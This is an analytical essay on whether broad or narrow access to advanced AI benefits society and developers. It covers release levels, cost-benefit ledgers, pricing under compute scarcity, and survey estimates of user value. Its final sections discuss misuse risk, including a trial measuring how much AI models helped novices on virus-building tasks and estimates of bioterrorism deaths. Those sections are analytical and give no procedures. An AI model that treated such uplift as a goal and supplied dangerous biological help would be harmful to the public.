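# Who should have advanced AI: the costs and benefits of broad access, and the incentives to keep it for a few

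## The two questions and how to set them up

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) decide who may use it. They can keep a system in-house, share it with a few partners, sell access to the public, or publish it for anyone to copy. This decision matters more as the systems improve, and it would matter most with transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The first question is whether society benefits, on balance, when very capable systems are widely available. The second is whether the companies that build these systems gain by making them widely available. The answers can differ because a company's profit doesn't reflect much of its decision's effect on everyone else.

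Academic debate over how openly AI developers should share their work began when Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether more openness would be good for the world. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, reported on a meeting of academic and industry leaders at Asilomar in California. The organisers explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) that they wanted to find out whether the field shared a vision of AI and, if so, what it was. The meeting produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Principle 14, on shared benefit, states that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, asked several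 scholars what they thought of it. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, read it as advance notice that advanced AI will not belong only to the person, company or nation that gets it first.

Principle 15 instead concerns the prosperity that AI creates, which the signatories also wanted to see shared. Money can be shared without access, and access without money. A government could let one firm keep a transformative system to itself, tax the profits heavily and send every household a payment, which would spread the money but not the access. A firm could also sell the system to anyone and keep all the earnings. Payments can make up for some of what people lose when they lack access, though probably not for a loss of power. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that early access to superior decision-making tools would widen gaps in power as well as wealth, and could help dictators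 stay in place. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, worried that people would benefit only as far as they could afford to.

### The range of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted releases of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) into six levels. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not even know it exists. The second is staged release. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. At the third and fourth levels, the model stays on machines that the developer or a cloud provider runs. Ordinary users reach it through a web page at the third level, as with ChatGPT, and programmers connect their own software to it at the fourth, through an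 interface called an API. At the fifth level, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. At the sixth, the developer also publishes the training data, code and documentation. Seger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people tend to call both of the last two levels "open-source". "Open weights" is the more exact name for what matters most here, because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

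A developer also has to choose between admitting everyone and admitting only people it has vetted. Solaiman treats this gate as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. Gates work far better on hosted systems, because the host can watch what users do, limit how fast they do it and cut them off. Gated hosting is called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) traces to Shevlane. That proposal would have regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers. A vetted partner who downloads a model can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, hosted first and downloadable later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Once weights are out, users can strip away the safety controls and nobody can recall the copies.

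Access is *broad* when anyone who accepts ordinary terms and pays the price can use the strongest systems, and *narrow* when only the developer or a small set of users chosen by the developer or a government can use them. Broad access need not be open, because a developer can offer hosted access to everyone while keeping the weights private.

Releasing a model's weights does not make it usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it took in early 2025 to run two large open-weight models on one's own hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight top-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth. Anyone could send a million tokens (fragments of words) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic kept private, for $3. These prices will have changed since.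 An open model may still reach as many people as a closed one if other companies buy the hardware and rent out the model by the token. The lasting difference is that the developer of an open model can no longer cut off anyone's access to it.

### How cost-benefit analysis works

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a project is worth doing. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual that British departments must follow for proposals involving significant public spending, gives a fair picture of the routine. The analyst starts from a baseline, what would happen without the project, and lists everyone whom the project would leave better or worse off. Each effect then gets a value, in money where possible. Uncertain effects count in proportion to their probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50 billion enters as an expected loss of £50 million. Later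 effects count for less than earlier ones, which economists call discounting. Then the analyst adds everything up:

> net present social value = sum over all years *t* of (expected benefits − expected costs in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate. At the British rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 of benefit five years from now counts as £842 today.

Transfers such as taxes and fines don't change the total, because the recipient gains exactly what the payer loses. The price of a product cancels out in the same way. This leaves social surplus, which is the value of the good to everyone affected minus the cost of providing it.

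The answer can change depending on whose costs and benefits are counted. The UK government, with few exceptions, counts only effects on UK residents, but an AI release reaches users and victims in every country. The totals below include everyone, so a government counting only its own residents could reach a different total for the same release.

Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reduced the method to three commitments: to state one's valuations openly, to judge decisions by their consequences, and to add up the costs and benefits. On his broad version, the jailing of a dissident can count as a bad consequence in itself, whatever else follows from it. A *pure* cost-benefit analysis counts rights, fairness and proper procedure only through their effects on people's welfare, so the jailing matters only for the suffering and fear it causes. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at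 California Polytechnic, raised the standard objection in his conversation with Conn: this kind of reasoning might justify severe harm to a small group whenever the rest gained enough. He suspected that the shared-benefit principle implicitly relied on it.

Transformative AI also strains the method because its effects would be so large. The UK government tells its analysts to ignore effects on national output, largely because most projects are too small to change it. A technology on the scale of the industrial revolution would change output a great deal, and with it the discount rate used to appraise the technology. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, break the 3.5% rate into half a percentage point for impatience, one point for the risk of catastrophe, and two points for expected growth, since an extra pound means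 less to people who are richer. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the same formula would give a rate of 11.5%, and £1,000 due in thirty years would be worth about £38 today instead of about £356.

Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for projects that insure society against disaster. Some limits on access might belong in the second group. For transformational projects, they advised against relying on a fixed schedule of rates and recommended an explicit welfare analysis instead.

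So nobody should expect one trustworthy figure for the value of broad access. The exercise can still be useful. Sen pointed out that choosing well only requires avoiding any option that is worse than another available one, and the same option may turn out worse under a wide range of plausible weights.

### Society's ledger

For access, the project being appraised is a move from internal use to vetted partners, from vetted partners to hosted access for anyone, or from hosted access to open weights. Each of these steps has its own costs and benefits, so if one is worthwhile, that is only weak evidence that the next one is.

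> net gain to society = U + D + P − M − L − I

**U** is the added benefit to users. It equals what the system is worth to the people who newly get it, minus the cost of the chips, electricity and labour needed to serve them.

**D** is the added protection that defenders provide. When a hospital's security team finds and reports a hole in widely used software, it also protects other hospitals that run it, even though they took no part in buying the model. Economists call such an effect an externality, a gain or harm that falls on people outside the transaction.

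**P** is the avoided harm from concentrated control, meaning the harm a small group with sole use of the strongest systems might have done to everyone else, weighted by its likelihood.

**M** is added misuse that society can recover from, such as fraud or a repairable cyberattack. It forms a pair with P. *Distribution*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, contrasts "bottom-up" misuse by members of the public, which grows as access widens, with "top-down" misuse by officials and elites, which grows as control tightens.

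**L** is the expected loss that nobody can undo. It has its own entry partly because such losses can be rare and enormous, and the usual ranges around a central estimate tend to miss them. It also has its own entry because of timing, since a developer that starts with narrow access can widen it later but can't take back weights it has published. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the UK government suggests real options analysis, which considers the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

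**I** is any loss of incentive to develop new systems. A firm that expects to earn less from its next system may invest less in it, so the system's benefits arrive later or never. I can be negative, meaning a gain, when wider access brings in more paying customers. It is most likely to be a real loss with open weights, because rivals can then sell access to the same model without paying to train it.

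All six entries measure a change from the baseline, and the baseline includes every substitute, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy, or an earlier open release. M therefore covers only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Advocates of release often make this point, but if an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere, then so can a student or a hospital, and U and D shrink along with M.

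### The developer's ledger

A developer deciding whether to take the same step faces a shorter sum:

> gain to the developer = R − X − C − sH

**R** is the added revenue. **X** is the exclusive profit the firm gives up by letting others have the system. Economists call this kind of profit a rent, because the holder earns it only while others lack what it has. **C** is the cost of serving the new users. **H** is all the harm from wider access, M and L together, and *s* is the share of that harm the firm must pay for through damages, fines or lost customers.

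British officials draw up a similar pair of accounts for a project. The economic case covers effects on society as a whole, and the financial case covers only the money going in and out of public bodies. For access to AI, the two accounts differ as follows.

| Effect of widening access | In society's ledger | In the developer's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | All of it | Only the part that users pay for |
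| Payments from users | Cancel out | Revenue |
| Cost of serving users | A cost | A cost |
| Protection of third parties | A gain | Nothing, unless somebody pays for it |
| End of exclusive control | A gain, where control would have done harm | A loss of exclusive profit |
| Misuse | The full cost | The share the firm must pay |
| Losses that nobody can undo | The full cost | At most what the firm is worth |
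| Incentive to develop later systems | The value of those systems to everyone | The firm's own future profit |

Only the cost of serving users is the same in both columns. Differences in the other entries can lead a firm to provide too much access or too little. To see how, suppose a new customer values a year's use of a system at $100 and pays $60 for it. Serving the customer costs $20, the expected harm to outsiders is $50, the firm must pay a tenth of any harm, and all other entries are zero. Society gains $30 (100 − 20 − 50) and the firm gains $35 (60 − 20 − 5), so the firm makes the sale, which is the right choice for society too.

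If the expected harm rises to $90, society loses $10 from the sale, but the developer still makes $31, so it sells. If the harm is $50 again, but the customer is a competing business from which the developer could take $45 of profit by shutting it out, selling leaves the developer $10 worse off, so it refuses. Society would still have gained $30 from that sale, because the $45 would only have moved from one company to another.

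## What users gain from broad access

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call such a good non-rival. Bread is rival, because it is gone once someone eats it. If the price of a non-rival good is too high, some people go without a use that is worth more to them than it costs to provide, and nobody else gains from their loss. Pricing each use close to what it costs to provide keeps such losses small, so an existing model does the most good at about that price.

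### One price or several

Suppose demand for a hosted model follows the line P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of monthly subscriptions and P is the highest price, in dollars, at which the developer can sell that many. The most eager customer would pay almost $100, the fiftieth $50, and the ninetieth $10. Each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, and the developer has already paid for training.

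A developer that has no rivals and charges everyone the same price earns (P − 10) × Q, which here equals (90 − Q) × Q. Profit peaks at $2,025, when the price is $55 and 45 people subscribe. Those subscribers gain the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay, which totals ½ × 45 × 45, or $1,012.50. Another 45 people value the service at more than the $10 it costs to serve each of them but less than $55, so they don't subscribe, and another $1,012.50 of value is lost. At a price of $10, all 90 people subscribe and the gain is ½ × 90 × 90, or $4,050. So at $55 the developer takes half of the possible gain, users get a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost.

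The developer can recover some of the lost quarter by charging customers different prices, for example $70 for the thirty keenest and $40 for the next thirty.

| Pricing | Subscribers | Developer's profit | Users' gain | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price ($55) | 45 | $2,025 | $1,012.50 | $1,012.50 |
| Two tiers ($70, $40) | 60 | $2,700 | $900 | $450 |
| Five tiers ($85, $70, $55, $40, $25) | 75 | $3,375 | $562.50 | $112.50 |
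| Price at cost ($10) | 90 | $0 | $4,050 | $0 |

With *n* evenly spaced tiers, the loss is 4,050 ÷ (*n* + 1)², so it shrinks quickly as the developer adds tiers, but users' total gain shrinks too. When the developer moves from one price to two, the thirty customers willing to pay the most each pay $15 more, the next fifteen each pay $15 less, and fifteen people who had gone without join. Users as a group are $112.50 worse off, although an analyst who gives extra weight to gains for poorer people might still prefer the two tiers.

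Tiered pricing works only if the cheap tier doesn't satisfy customers who are willing to pay more. AI companies separate the tiers mainly by limiting how much work each plan allows. OpenAI added a $100 monthly plan below its $200 one in April 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* described a wider trend that spring of pricing ordinary chat separately from agent work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. The lowest tier is usually free. In the example, a price of zero would be slightly too low for society, because it would attract ten more people who value the service at less than the $10 it costs to serve them.

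### When computing power is scarce

The example assumes that the ninetieth subscriber costs no more to serve than the first. Any number of people can use the same model weights without leaving less for others, but a chip busy with one person's request has less capacity for anyone else's, and in 2026 developers have often had too few chips.

OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion a minute in late March 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Renting one of Nvidia's most advanced chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than two months earlier. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects because it lacked the computing power.

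Suppose the developer in the example has enough chips for only 30 subscribers, but 90 people want a place at $10 a month. If the developer assigns places at random, the average subscriber values the service at $55, and the total gain is 30 × (55 − 10), or $1,350. If it raises the price to $70, the 30 people who value the service most will buy, and the gain is 30 × (85 − 10), or $2,250. The shortage raises the cost of one more use far above $10, because that cost now includes what somebody else would have got from the same chips.

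A profit-maximising developer would charge the same $70, so while the shortage lasts, more chips would fix any harm its pricing does. The problem arises when it decides how many chips to buy, because a developer that charges everyone the same price would never want to serve more than 45 people.

When capacity is short, companies that offer broad access have to ration it. Raising prices was risky because they were competing fiercely for users, so they relied heavily on limits. Anthropic metered use on weekdays between 8am and 2pm Eastern time. For a while it also doubled allowances outside peak hours, which was sensible because using idle chips costs little. In August 2026, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits on two of its products for Plus subscribers but exempted those on the more expensive Pro plan (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). In September, it stopped accepting new customers for its $200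 plan because demand for a new model, Astra, had strained its systems (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

Limiting each person's use of a model may produce more value than letting a few people run it all day, because a person's first hour each day is probably worth more than the tenth. But a limit that exempts the top plan also pushes heavy users to pay more, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it comes from scarcity and how much from pricing strategy. Scarcity seems to have been the main reason for Anthropic's limits. After renting Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips, the company doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported.

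Shortages may well recur even as supply grows. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained that developers often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that buying too much could bankrupt the company. OpenAI ran short in September despite having 9.5 times as much computing power as in 2023. During a shortage, admitting a new user means serving somebody else less, so U in society's ledger shrinks to the difference between what the two users would have gained from the same chips.

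### Paying for the next model

A developer that sells at cost has nothing left over to pay for training. Suppose training the model in the example would cost $2,500. If a developer built the model and sold it for $10, society would gain $1,550, but the developer would lose the whole $2,500. A developer charging a single price would earn $2,025, which is too little to cover training, so it wouldn't build the model. With two tiers it would earn $2,700 and build it, and society would gain $1,100. High prices on an existing model can therefore be wasteful even though the model may exist only because the developer could charge them.

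Bostrom described the same trade-off for openness, by which he mostly meant publishing code and research. Opening up existing work helps immediately because more people can use it at little cost. The long-term effect is harder to judge. Bostrom drew on a tradition going back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which holds that monopoly profits reduce welfare today but give firms a reason to invest in innovation. The benefits of cheap and rapid spread could still outweigh the loss if openness slowed progress only slightly, but he thought the loss would plausibly far exceed those benefits if it slowed progress a lot.

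Bostrom also gave reasons why firms would go on investing without monopoly profits. They do research partly to keep up with research done elsewhere. Copying takes time, so whoever has an idea first gets a head start. A firm can give away its software and sell technical support for it. Talented researchers like to publish because it shows employers what they can do, so open organisations can recruit them more easily. Openness also saves rival teams from duplicating each other's work. He concluded that there may be no general answer to whether requiring more openness would speed up progress or slow it down.

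A rule requiring every developer to open its work lowers what each can expect to earn from its next idea. When a single laboratory opens its work for altruistic reasons, most of those expectations don't change, so Bostrom thought the case for openness was stronger there. But in a growth model he cites from the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free research can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

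Historically, innovators have kept very little of the value they created. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American firms captured only a tiny fraction of what society gained from their innovations. The figure usually cited is 2.2%, from an earlier version of the work on the second half of the twentieth century. It sometimes appears as about 3%, as in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), *What is Generative AI Worth?*. By contrast, the developer in the example above that charges a single price keeps two-thirds of the value it creates. The most likely reason for the gap is that an innovation keeps producing benefits long after competitors have copied it and brought the price down.

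A firm that expects to keep only a small share of the value it creates will turn down some releases that would greatly benefit everyone else. Suppose wider access to a model would be worth $1 billion to users, and the developer expects to keep 2% of that, or $20 million. If preparing the release costs $30 million, the developer won't do it, and society loses a net benefit of $970 million. A small share also gives the firm a reason to seek a larger one. Raising its share from 2% to 4% adds as much to profit as doubling the total value, and may be easier to achieve, through exclusive control.

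The 2.2% is an average over a whole economy and several decades, so it is a poor guide to any one release. A developer with no close rival might keep much more for a year or two. The estimate somewhat weakens the argument that innovation requires large profits, since American firms continued to innovate while keeping such a small share. But 2% of an enormous sum may have repaid their research costs many times over.

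### How much users say AI is worth to them

Most users get AI tools for free, so prices don't measure what they gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a single sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's use. People who give up a tool also stop paying for it, so the answers measure what users gain on top of the price.

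The average rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Across 115 million adult users, the 2026 average comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. Nguyen, one of the co-authors, has since added a third survey in *What is generative AI worth?*, which puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026.

The typical user gains far less than the average of $124.50 suggests. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, while 12% turned down even $500. The authors capped valuations at $500, so this 12% accounts for about $60 of the average, or nearly half. Some of these people may depend on AI for their living, in which case the true figure is higher. Others may have refused because no real money was at stake. The method can't distinguish between the two, so $172 billion is a rough figure.

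Sellers received much less than users did. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, and Collis estimated that about 93% of the American gains in 2024 went to consumers. The other 7% is more than Nordhaus's 2.2%, but it is revenue, and much of it is spent on running the models, so developers must keep a smaller share as profit.

These totals overstate what is at stake in most decisions about access, because the survey asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once. If a developer holds back its newest model, people can still use its older models and those of its rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, possibly because the average user can easily swap one for another. If every leading model reached the public six months late, users would lose the difference between the best existing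 model and the best one from six months earlier. The surveys don't measure that difference, which could be close to nothing for someone who mostly looks things up but large for a research chemist.

Average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, and total value rose only because more people were using AI. One possible reason for the decline is that recent improvements matter little to the typical user. Another is that the newest users value AI less than early users do, which would lower the average even if existing users valued it more than before.

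### What cheap open models would save

Open-weight models are priced close to the cost of computing, because the companies that rent them out compete with one another. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied how customers choose when these models are available. They used data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one connection and handles a little under 1% of the market.

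Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models on the paper's main measure. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on standard tests, and they usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier.

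Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where a customer had chosen a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Switching all of those customers to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimated that switching across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, and other ways of scaling up the result gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

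Nagle and Yue stress that test scores and prices leave out much of what a business cares about. A company may have built its software around one model, or may need a supplier that satisfies its regulator. Some customers avoid Chinese developers. Others mistakenly believe, for instance, that an open model would expose their private data. For customers with good reasons to stay with their current model, the "saving" is better understood as what they willingly pay for something the tests don't measure.

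The $24.8 billion is also mostly a transfer from the developers of closed models to their customers, so most of it wouldn't count as a gain to society. Society gains from a lower price when people who previously found AI too expensive start using it, or when a cheaper model needs fewer chips for the same work. Nagle and Yue didn't estimate either effect. Closed developers would lose a good part of the income that pays for their next models.

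### From access to results

Access to a capable model doesn't guarantee that someone will get much done with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who took up an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

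Programmers who had adopted AI coding tools up to and including autonomous agents recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program) and wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions for other people to use). More new apps appeared in the app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied.

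Their explanation is that people still have to do the later stages of the work. Somebody must review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. The authors estimate that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human effort that follows is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For a simplified case in which code and review matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

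> output = (½ × *code*^−3 + ½ × *review*^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, so does output. Ten times as much code raises output to 1.26, and adding more code can't raise it further. If the team also doubles its reviewing, output reaches 2.51.

The programmers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so just as they were getting busier. Randomised trials avoid that problem. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three of them, covering 4,867 programmers, and found that an early tool that suggested code as people typed raised completed tasks by 26%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. That is roughly consistent with the 40% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found for the same kind of tool. The evidence on newer tools is less settled. Demirer and colleagues cite one trial in which agents made experienced programmers 19% less productive.

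The 30% rise in releases probably understates what these programmers gained, because it doesn't count any time they saved by finishing the same work sooner, or software that companies write for their own use. Still, estimating the benefits of access from the speed of single tasks would give far too large a number.

Other kinds of work have bottlenecks too. An insurer that gives its claims staff a capable model will get faster drafts, but the same few managers still have to approve every large claim. To settle claims faster, the insurer has to change who may approve what, connect the model to its records and teach staff to spot the model's mistakes. These changes cost money before they earn any, which helps explain why productivity figures tend to lag behind the adoption of a major new technology. Individuals face a similar hurdle because, as Bostrom pointed out, even free software helps only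 people with the skill to use it.

People can only start to learn a system and reorganise around it once they have it, so a year's delay in access may delay the larger, later gains by a year as well as the small early ones.

Bottlenecks also affect who should get a system first. A narrow release could in principle keep much of the measured value, because so much of it goes to a small group. If only the 12% of users who refused $500 had kept their AI tools, about half of the value in the survey would have remained, compared with about 12% for a random 12% of users. But a developer that picks its users has no reliable way to find the first group. Outsiders can't easily see who has the right problem, skills and colleagues, and vetting selects for trustworthiness instead. With broad access, people who can make good use of a system find that out for themselves.

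## What misuse adds to the cost of broad access

Broad access also lets people with harmful aims find out what a system can do for them. The harm they do goes under M in society's ledger if society can recover from it, and under L if it can't. Both entries come from the same product:

> expected harm per year = people able to attack × share who try × chance of success × damage × (1 − share of the damage that defences prevent)

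Suppose 1,000 people have the skills for a certain kind of cyberattack. Each year, one in a hundred of them tries it, and 10% of the attempts succeed. Each success would do $20 million of damage, but backups and quick repairs prevent half of it. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Then a developer releases a model that doubles the number of people able to attack and raises the success rate to 15%. The expected harm rises by $20 million, to $30 million a year.

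If defenders use the same model to prevent 80% of the damage instead of half, the harm is $12 million, only $2 million more than before the release. Above about 83%, attacks do less harm than before the release. This improvement in defence belongs under D in society's ledger, so subtracting it from M as well would count it twice.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar method for real cases. Analysts first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change if models reached certain scores on relevant tests, and run many simulations to see how the experts' uncertainty affects the total.

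AI helps some attackers more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people working alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same information because its members pool their skills and equipment. Insiders can get round the checks on who may use a system and for what. States are already so capable that a model adds proportionately little, but a small improvement to a state's weapons programme could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner's plans.

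### Marginal risk

Only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, should count as a cost of releasing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for assessing this risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judges six of them incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

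Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding security flaws to attack. Software that hunts for such flaws existed long before language models, defenders can use it too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo editors had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them on an ordinary laptop, and no developer could switch the models off.

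The first verdict dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much less reliable in 2026.

Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. An open release may add a lot of risk compared with having no such model, but little compared with a hosted model whose filters attackers can already bypass. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that hosted models are safe.

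A fixed limit on marginal risk can fail when many models are released in succession. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the yearly probability of a disaster by less than half a percentage point above the level left by earlier releases. Ten models that each add 0.4 points would all pass, and together they would add 4 points. The regulator can avoid this by weighing each model's added risk against its added benefit, which is probably also small for the tenth model.

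### How much risk the benefits can outweigh

Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer a way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release. A break-even calculation is one way to start. Suppose broad access to the strongest systems is worth $200 billion a year after subtracting all smaller costs, and its one large danger is a catastrophe that would kill a million people.

Suppose also that each death counts as a loss of $10 million. Economists get such figures from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

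> break-even rise in yearly probability = yearly benefit ÷ (deaths × value per death)

In this example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so broad access does more good than harm unless it raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points, or one extra catastrophe every 50 years on average. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the limit falls to 0.02 percentage points, or one extra catastrophe every 5,000 years.

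| Yearly benefit of access | Limit if one million would die | Limit if 100 million would die |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.2 points | 0.002 points |
| $200 billion | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| $2 trillion | 20 points | 0.2 points |

The $200 billion figure is close to the survey totals for all AI tools in the United States, so it is probably too high for a decision about one new model, though it could be far too low for transformative AI.

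The example counts only deaths and leaves out illness, economic damage and people who would never be born, all of which would lower the limits. It also treats 100 million deaths as a hundred times as bad as a million. At $10 million each, 100 million deaths come to $1,000 trillion, many times what the world economy produces in a year, so the figure no longer reflects what anyone could pay. Finally, the example assumes that the added risk lasts exactly as long as the benefit.

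Nobody could observe a rise of 0.02 points directly, because that would take thousands of years of records. Estimates have to come from the separate factors in the product.

### Evidence from biology

The best direct evidence on whether AI gives more people dangerous skills comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

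Four of the people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, and at the actual success rate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

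After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. So the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't help beginners enormously. The researchers supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate, so finishing all of them would fall well short of making a weapon.

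Whether newer models would help more depends on why the trial's results were poor. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent bad advice. It reports that 2026 models are more accurate. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial with these models could turn out quite differently. If the obstacle was practical skill, which people mostly learn by watching and doing, better text would help less. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource.

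Beginners using a model may also do worse than the model does alone. The Hindustan Times reported that recent models alone scored 55% to 61% on a test of 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, while novices using models scored 28%. Experts who answered parts of the test averaged 22%. A model's high score therefore doesn't show that its users can do as well.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the trial's outcome. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. After learning the result, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

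### From test scores to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates every factor in the product for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to do this would then rise from about 89,000 to 981,000.

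Righetti estimates that even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, only about 0.3 in a million would attempt a biological attack each year, and that roughly one attack in five would start an epidemic. By Righetti's estimate, broad access to AI would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. The eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower median estimates, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 a year to 8,000.

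An annual benefit of $200 billion would outweigh a cost of $100 billion. But the 14,000 is the median of a very wide range, from 1,200 to 305,000, and cost-benefit analysis should use the mean, which the worst cases pull up. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve once deaths are plotted on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, or about 50,000 extra deaths a year. At $10 million each, these would cost $500 billion. The benefit of access therefore exceeds the median cost but not the mean cost, though both costs come from the same estimates.

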